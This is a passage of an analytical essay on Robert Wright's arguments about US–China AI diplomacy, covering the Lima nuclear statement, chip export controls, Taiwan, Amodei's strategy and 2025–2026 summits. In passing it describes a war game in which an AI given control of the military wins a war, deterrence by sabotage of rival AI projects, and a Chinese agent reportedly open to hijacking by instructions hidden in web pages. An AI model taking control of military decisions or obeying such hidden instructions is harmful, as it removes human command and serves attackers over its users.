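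Labenz overstates the presidents' commitment by paraphrasing it as keeping AI out of the nuclear chain of command. That would exclude a system that advises the president, and perhaps one that analyses warning data, but the actual sentence allows both.

Nonzero came closest to judging this sort of agreement in *Biden's Legacy Is a New Cold War*, a NonZero Newsletter essay from about the same time that may not be by Wright. The essay credits Biden with reopening communication with Xi in late 2023 but argues that such "limited forms of cooperation have done little to bring down tensions". It doesn't mention the Lima statement.

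Wright's 2023 argument suggests a similar judgement, though this is only an inference. The statement fits his idea of a non-zero-sum game, since both countries would lose from a nuclear war started by a machine. But it came with no monitoring, and the Lima meeting showed little sign of the broader détente he wanted. Xi objected again there to American export controls on chips, and Biden defended them.

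### The statement since 2024

In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that it remained to be seen whether current or future administrations would follow through. He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, though he thought it almost certain to enter the systems around them. A year later, Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to build AI tools into nuclear command and control to process more information faster. The assessments differ partly because they are a year apart, but both describe AI spreading through uses that inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the Lima sentence does not restrict.

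Kimball considered the principle of keeping a human "in the loop" necessary but insufficient, the same judgement that the Arms Control Association had made in the month of the Lima meeting. Nearly two years on, he wrote, there were still no agreed definitions, rules of the road or means of holding governments to account. He proposed several remedies, which bear on different parts of the problem:

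- Automated "firebreaks" in command systems would block an AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation.
- If governments gave up plans for prompt retaliation, a president would have more time to question a machine's advice.
- Regular reports and independent audits could bring to light the use of AI in analysing warnings.

All of this would require sustained talks between the nuclear powers. In January 2026, Sullivan called for senior-level diplomacy that would build on Lima and Geneva. But according to Kimball, the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February. He urged Trump and Xi to begin talks on nuclear risk and AI at their September summit in Washington. At the summit, they agreed on a more general dialogue about AI.

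Human control came up again when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent afterwards described an agreement on involving humans in military decisions, which covers far more than the Lima statement because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. But a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and one official's account of a conversation is a weaker commitment than a sentence both governments published.

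## Why Wright thinks talks fall short while the chip war continues

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, when the Biden administration barred sales of the most powerful AI processors and of the equipment for making them. The administration then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of that equipment, to follow. Wright calls this the chip war, and he explained at length why he opposes it in a conversation with Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, ten days after the Lima meeting. He thinks the controls make war more likely and destroy the trust that a serious agreement on AI would need.

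### Taiwan

Wright's most specific argument is about Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, an island China claims. A few years earlier, he said, both China and the West got such chips from TSMC's factories. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly have shut the factories down, because retreating American forces might have bombed them or the Dutch company ASML could have stopped supporting their machines. Both sides therefore had an incentive to avoid war, which Wright compared to mutually assured destruction. Export controls cut China off from the best chips and so removed much of that incentive for China. They also pushed China to build its own chip industry, which might leave it better supplied than the West with mid-range chips after a war.

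Wright said "you can't argue with the game theory", and he is right that a country with less to lose has less reason to hold back. But we can't tell from game theory how large this effect is. Wright listed other things that deter China, including sanctions and the weakness of its economy. Labenz added that cars and many other products also need chips from Taiwan, though Wright replied that many of these are low-performance. If AI chips are a small part of what China would lose in a war, the controls only slightly weaken its reasons to avoid one. A defender of the controls could also say that they slow the Chinese military's use of AI and so lower its chance of winning.

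The danger grows if Chinese leaders think superintelligence is close, because they would then want to cut off America's chips as soon as possible. Labenz said the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz had replied by asking why, in that case, the factories were still standing, and had answered that Chinese leaders didn't yet believe it "in their gut". Wright thought they were only starting to take the idea seriously. China has not attacked Taiwan in the two years since, but this is weak evidence against Wright, who never said an attack was likely in any particular year.

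### The case for a democratic lead

Wright's main opponent in the conversation was Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies get ahead in powerful AI by building quickly and denying its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the other benefits with countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually do better to "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei still held this broad view in 2026, when he wrote of using AI "to defeat our autocratic adversaries" in a statement quoted in Forever Wars' *America Doesn't Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*.

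The case for this strategy is stronger than Wright sometimes allows. If powerful AI is only a few years away and will give whoever has it a large military advantage, some country will be ahead, and voters in a democracy can at least remove leaders who abuse that advantage. Chips are the easiest ingredient to control because very few companies can make them, while ideas and software spread easily. A lead may also make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose essay *Situational Awareness* Wright also criticized, argued that a country well ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, whereas a country barely ahead can't pause without risking its lead.

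A lead may also bring bargaining power, since a country short of chips has a reason to offer something for them. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations recommended "targeted dialogue, maximum pressure". According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026), he thought Beijing worried more about falling further behind the United States than about what non-state actors might do with dangerous models. If he is right, appeals to a shared danger alone will do little to persuade China.

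Wright objects first to the idea of an existential struggle between democracies and autocracies, which he thinks becomes "a self-fulfilling prophecy". When Washington sanctions many authoritarian governments, they draw together and look like the single hostile bloc Washington assumed they were. He also sees no good evidence that China wants other countries to copy its form of government. He thinks China will do business with anyone, and that Americans are projecting their own habit of trying to remake other countries. But a government can coerce other countries without trying to change how they are governed. In 2020, China restricted imports from Australia after Canberra called for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Someone can therefore accept Wright's account of Chinese ideology and still not want Beijing to lead in AI.

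He also found Amodei's bargain "alarmingly vague" about what China would have to do. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese regime was supposed to survive the bargain. Wright doubted that the United States could spend years making China hate it and then convince China of its good intentions, particularly since American foreign policy changes with each president.

It is also unclear whether the controls work. In *The real message from China's latest AI sensation*, Wright and Echols (2025) suggested that tightening them might be "a fool's errand", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the frontier despite them. Amodei had already argued that DeepSeek's results fitted the industry's normal fall in costs, and that the controls would matter more once the best systems needed millions of chips. Both views could be partly right, since controls can slow a country down without stopping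 it.

Wright's most serious objection is that the race could become most dangerous just before somebody wins it. He takes this from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. If two nuclear powers both believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack before the other gets there. Discussing his book *The God Test* on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Wright pointed out that the belief need not be true to have this effect (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026). The paper offers somewhat more hope, arguing that the threat of sabotage might deter both countries from trying to dominate. Wright thought the subject important enough to email subscribers his podcast with Hendrycks, *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, which he said he rarely does.

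Labenz had just played through a similar scenario in a four-hour war game at a conference in Berkeley. In the game, set in 2027, China was slightly behind and short of chips, and it went to war over Taiwan because it feared it would soon have no options left. The players thought either side might win. The American president then gave an AI control of the military, and the AI won the war. Earlier, Labenz, playing the AI companies' safety teams, had asked OpenAI to slow down, but the player representing the company refused because of China. The players invented these events, so the game is evidence only of what people in the field find plausible.

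Amodei's strategy therefore depends on the prediction that China will give in when it falls far enough behind, and won't lash out first, while Wright's depends on the prediction that China would answer American restraint with its own.

### When talking changes behaviour

A small example shows why this disagreement matters for talks. The numbers, which are illustrative and not from Wright, give one country's payoff. The other country faces the same choices.

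| This country's choice | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays little | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if racing alone pays a lot | 4 | 1 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a country that rushes ahead endangers itself. A country that is sure the other will hold back should do the same, since that is worth 3 rather than 2. If it puts the probability of the other holding back at *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Talks that raised each side's confidence in the other from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore move both from racing to holding back, even if neither made a concession.

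If racing alone is worth 4, the payoffs are those of the arms race described earlier, and racing is better however much the country trusts the other. Talking doesn't help unless it leads to a way of catching and punishing cheats. If inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *q*, and being caught leaves it with nothing, racing alone is worth 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 when *q* is above one quarter. But if winning the race meant dominating the world and was worth 30, inspectors would have to catch more than 90 per cent of cheats.

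Wright thinks a race harms even the country that wins it, because AI would disrupt its society too quickly and dangerous systems would cross its borders. His view is closer to the first case, while Amodei's belief in a decisive lead is closer to the second. China may take the chip controls as proof that the United States is already racing, and trust it less. Defenders of the controls can answer that they reduce what China could gain by racing, which makes restraint more attractive.

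### Wright's alternative

In *AI and the China Question* (2024), Wright told Labenz that he had an alternative, but that "it's vague, unfortunately". He explained it later in the conversation, in the part reserved for Nonzero's paying subscribers. He said that AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, but that the United States could still solve this problem with a country like Britain, because neither feels threatened by the other. He wanted the United States and China to trust each other enough to let the other's inspectors into their data centres and to exchange credible data regularly.

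To get there, Washington would first stop making good relations depend on changes inside China. Wright called the treatment of the Uyghurs horrible but said the United States had no leverage over it and sanctions had cost innocent Uyghurs their jobs. The two presidents would then try to set the dispute over Taiwan aside. Xi would promise not to invade or stage threatening military displays for the rest of the American president's term. The American president would stop sending weapons to Taiwan and do everything possible to prevent visits like Nancy Pelosi's in 2022. They would also agree on rules for the disputed islands near the Philippines. After that, they could discuss how to reassure each other that neither was secretly building an AI to dominate the world.

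The plan is fairly specific about Taiwan but vague about AI. Wright did not say what inspectors would look for, which systems the rules would limit or what would happen to a country that cheated. He also did not say when the United States should lift the chip controls, although he had spent much of the conversation attacking them. His Taiwan bargain would last only one presidency and would depend on two leaders trusting each other, so it shares the weakness he found in Amodei's plan. The bargain would also conflict with the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which commits the United States to making defensive arms available to the island.

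Wright was confident that China would not refuse such an offer and that Washington had never tried it. "If they say no, fine. You tried," he said. A refusal would do little harm. The greater risk is that China would accept, then break its promise after Taiwan had gone several years without new American weapons.

### The "G-2" and *The God Test*

In October 2025 Trump and Xi showed, on a small scale, the restraint Wright wanted. The United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its technology restrictions to many more Chinese companies, and China suspended new limits on exports of rare-earth minerals. Wright praised the exchange in NonZero Newsletter's *NYT's Dangerous Distortion of the Trump-XI Summit*, an essay signed "RW". *The New York Times* had quoted a critic who faulted Trump for putting a national security issue into a trade negotiation. Wright replied that each country's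 measure had made it harder for the other to get technology it considered vital to its security, so Trump had received a security concession in return for his own.

Before the summit, Trump had posted that "the g2 will be convening shortly". Wright thought this was mostly vanity, but argued that the rational policy would be to form a real G-2, with the two countries meeting regularly to settle their differences and stabilize the world. He thought Trump's pragmatism made him more open to this than Biden, who had begun by "sanctioning and hectoring" Beijing over human rights.

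By Wright's own account, the deal only restored the situation before the latest round of restrictions, so the older chip controls stayed in place. The deal also doesn't clearly favour his approach over McGuire's, because although the two countries traded away technology restrictions, China won its concession by retaliating, which is a form of pressure. The truce remained fragile. In September 2026 the governments extended it by only two months and left technology restrictions for the next round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

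In *The God Test*, Wright responds to the objection that the United States can't regulate AI because China would then win. Sinica titled its podcast interview about the book *But China!*, after his name for this objection. Wright answers in part that beating China wouldn't protect Americans from threats that cross borders, such as an engineered pandemic or a self-replicating hacking program. The year before, he and Echols had given the milder example of Manus, a Chinese AI agent that carries out tasks online. Critics said it lacked safeguards against malicious instructions hidden in web pages, which could take control of it. Chip controls don't keep such an agent off American networks.

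Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Wright for *Scaling Laws*, objected that even extreme China hawks would like to cooperate if they could. He said the difficulty was finding institutions that would stop one side from taking advantage of the other, and he asked whether Wright's answer amounted to world government. Wright said he preferred "global governance", meaning rules that many countries make together, with as little central power as possible. He opposed a single world authority because, if it became totalitarian, no rival state would be left to check it. He added that the United States and China could do much between themselves without any global body. His answer leaves open how a decentralized system would make a superpower obey. When Rozenshtein pressed him on how to bring this about, Wright talked about overcoming tribal psychology and learning to see other people's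 points of view.

### The summits of 2026

Wright welcomed the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi agreed to in Beijing in May 2026. A first-person essay on the summit in NonZero Newsletter, evidently by him, noted that the talks would focus mainly on keeping non-state actors from misusing AI. He expected the agenda to grow as the danger became clearer, and was content for the moment that the two countries "are going to start talking". He saw Trump's dislike of international governance as an obstacle, and credited Xi with a more active role in international institutions.

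In July Wright returned to the subject in *The coming US-China rapprochement*, which discusses Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. Harris had said that the US might have to consider a treaty with China. The Trump administration had recently kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks, and Harris feared that China would exploit such pauses to catch up. He saw two ways to prevent this: a treaty that each side could verify, or "sub-threshold warfare", hostile action against China's AI industry that stops short of open war. Harris was open to a treaty without wanting friendlier relations, which suggests that the two countries may not need a détente before they negotiate a treaty.

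Wright granted that narrow agreements were possible between adversaries but thought they would not be enough. He expected AI to require ever more detailed coordination, supported by close economic, scientific and cultural ties. Such ties would bring what he called "organic transparency", the knowledge of another country that comes from dealing with it constantly. This adds to the inspectors and regular data exchanges he discussed with Labenz in 2024. A visiting researcher might hear about a project that inspectors would miss. But informal contact is least likely to reveal a secret military programme, which each government would most want to know about.

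Wright does not think talks are useless while the two countries remain rivals. Neither essay mentions the chip controls. He is not known to have commented on the Washington summit in September, the Shenzhen meeting in November or the new US–China chip rule that took effect that month.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Until then, a Chinese company that couldn't import advanced American chips could often rent time on them in another country. Labenz gave the example in 2024 of an Amazon data centre in Singapore, and guessed that Washington might restrict such rentals next. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to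 Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The presidents talked about AI despite the rule, so the chip war evidently doesn't make talks impossible. The record better fits the milder claim that it keeps them shallow. The September summit launched the dialogue but left technology competition unresolved, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted. Neither government has announced any monitoring. But talks might be just as shallow without the controls, because AI is hard to inspect and neither government likes outsiders looking at its most advanced technology.

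It is also unclear why the governments resumed talks in 2026. The truce of the previous October may have helped, as Wright would expect. But new models had also begun finding security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent had warned that AI could be used to attack American banks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Fear of such threats can lead rivals to talk even if trust between them hasn't improved.

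The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule, according to the announcement by BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had led the American side in the September talks on AI. The administration therefore seems to have chosen to talk and tighten the controls at the same time, much as McGuire had recommended. In McGuire's view, this gives China more reason to bargain, while in Wright's it gives China less reason to believe that the United States would ever hold back.

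Wright's argument about Taiwan implies a further drawback, though he has not drawn this conclusion himself. As long as Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad, they still depended on TSMC's factories, so China still had something to lose if a war destroyed them. The new rule reduces that potential loss.
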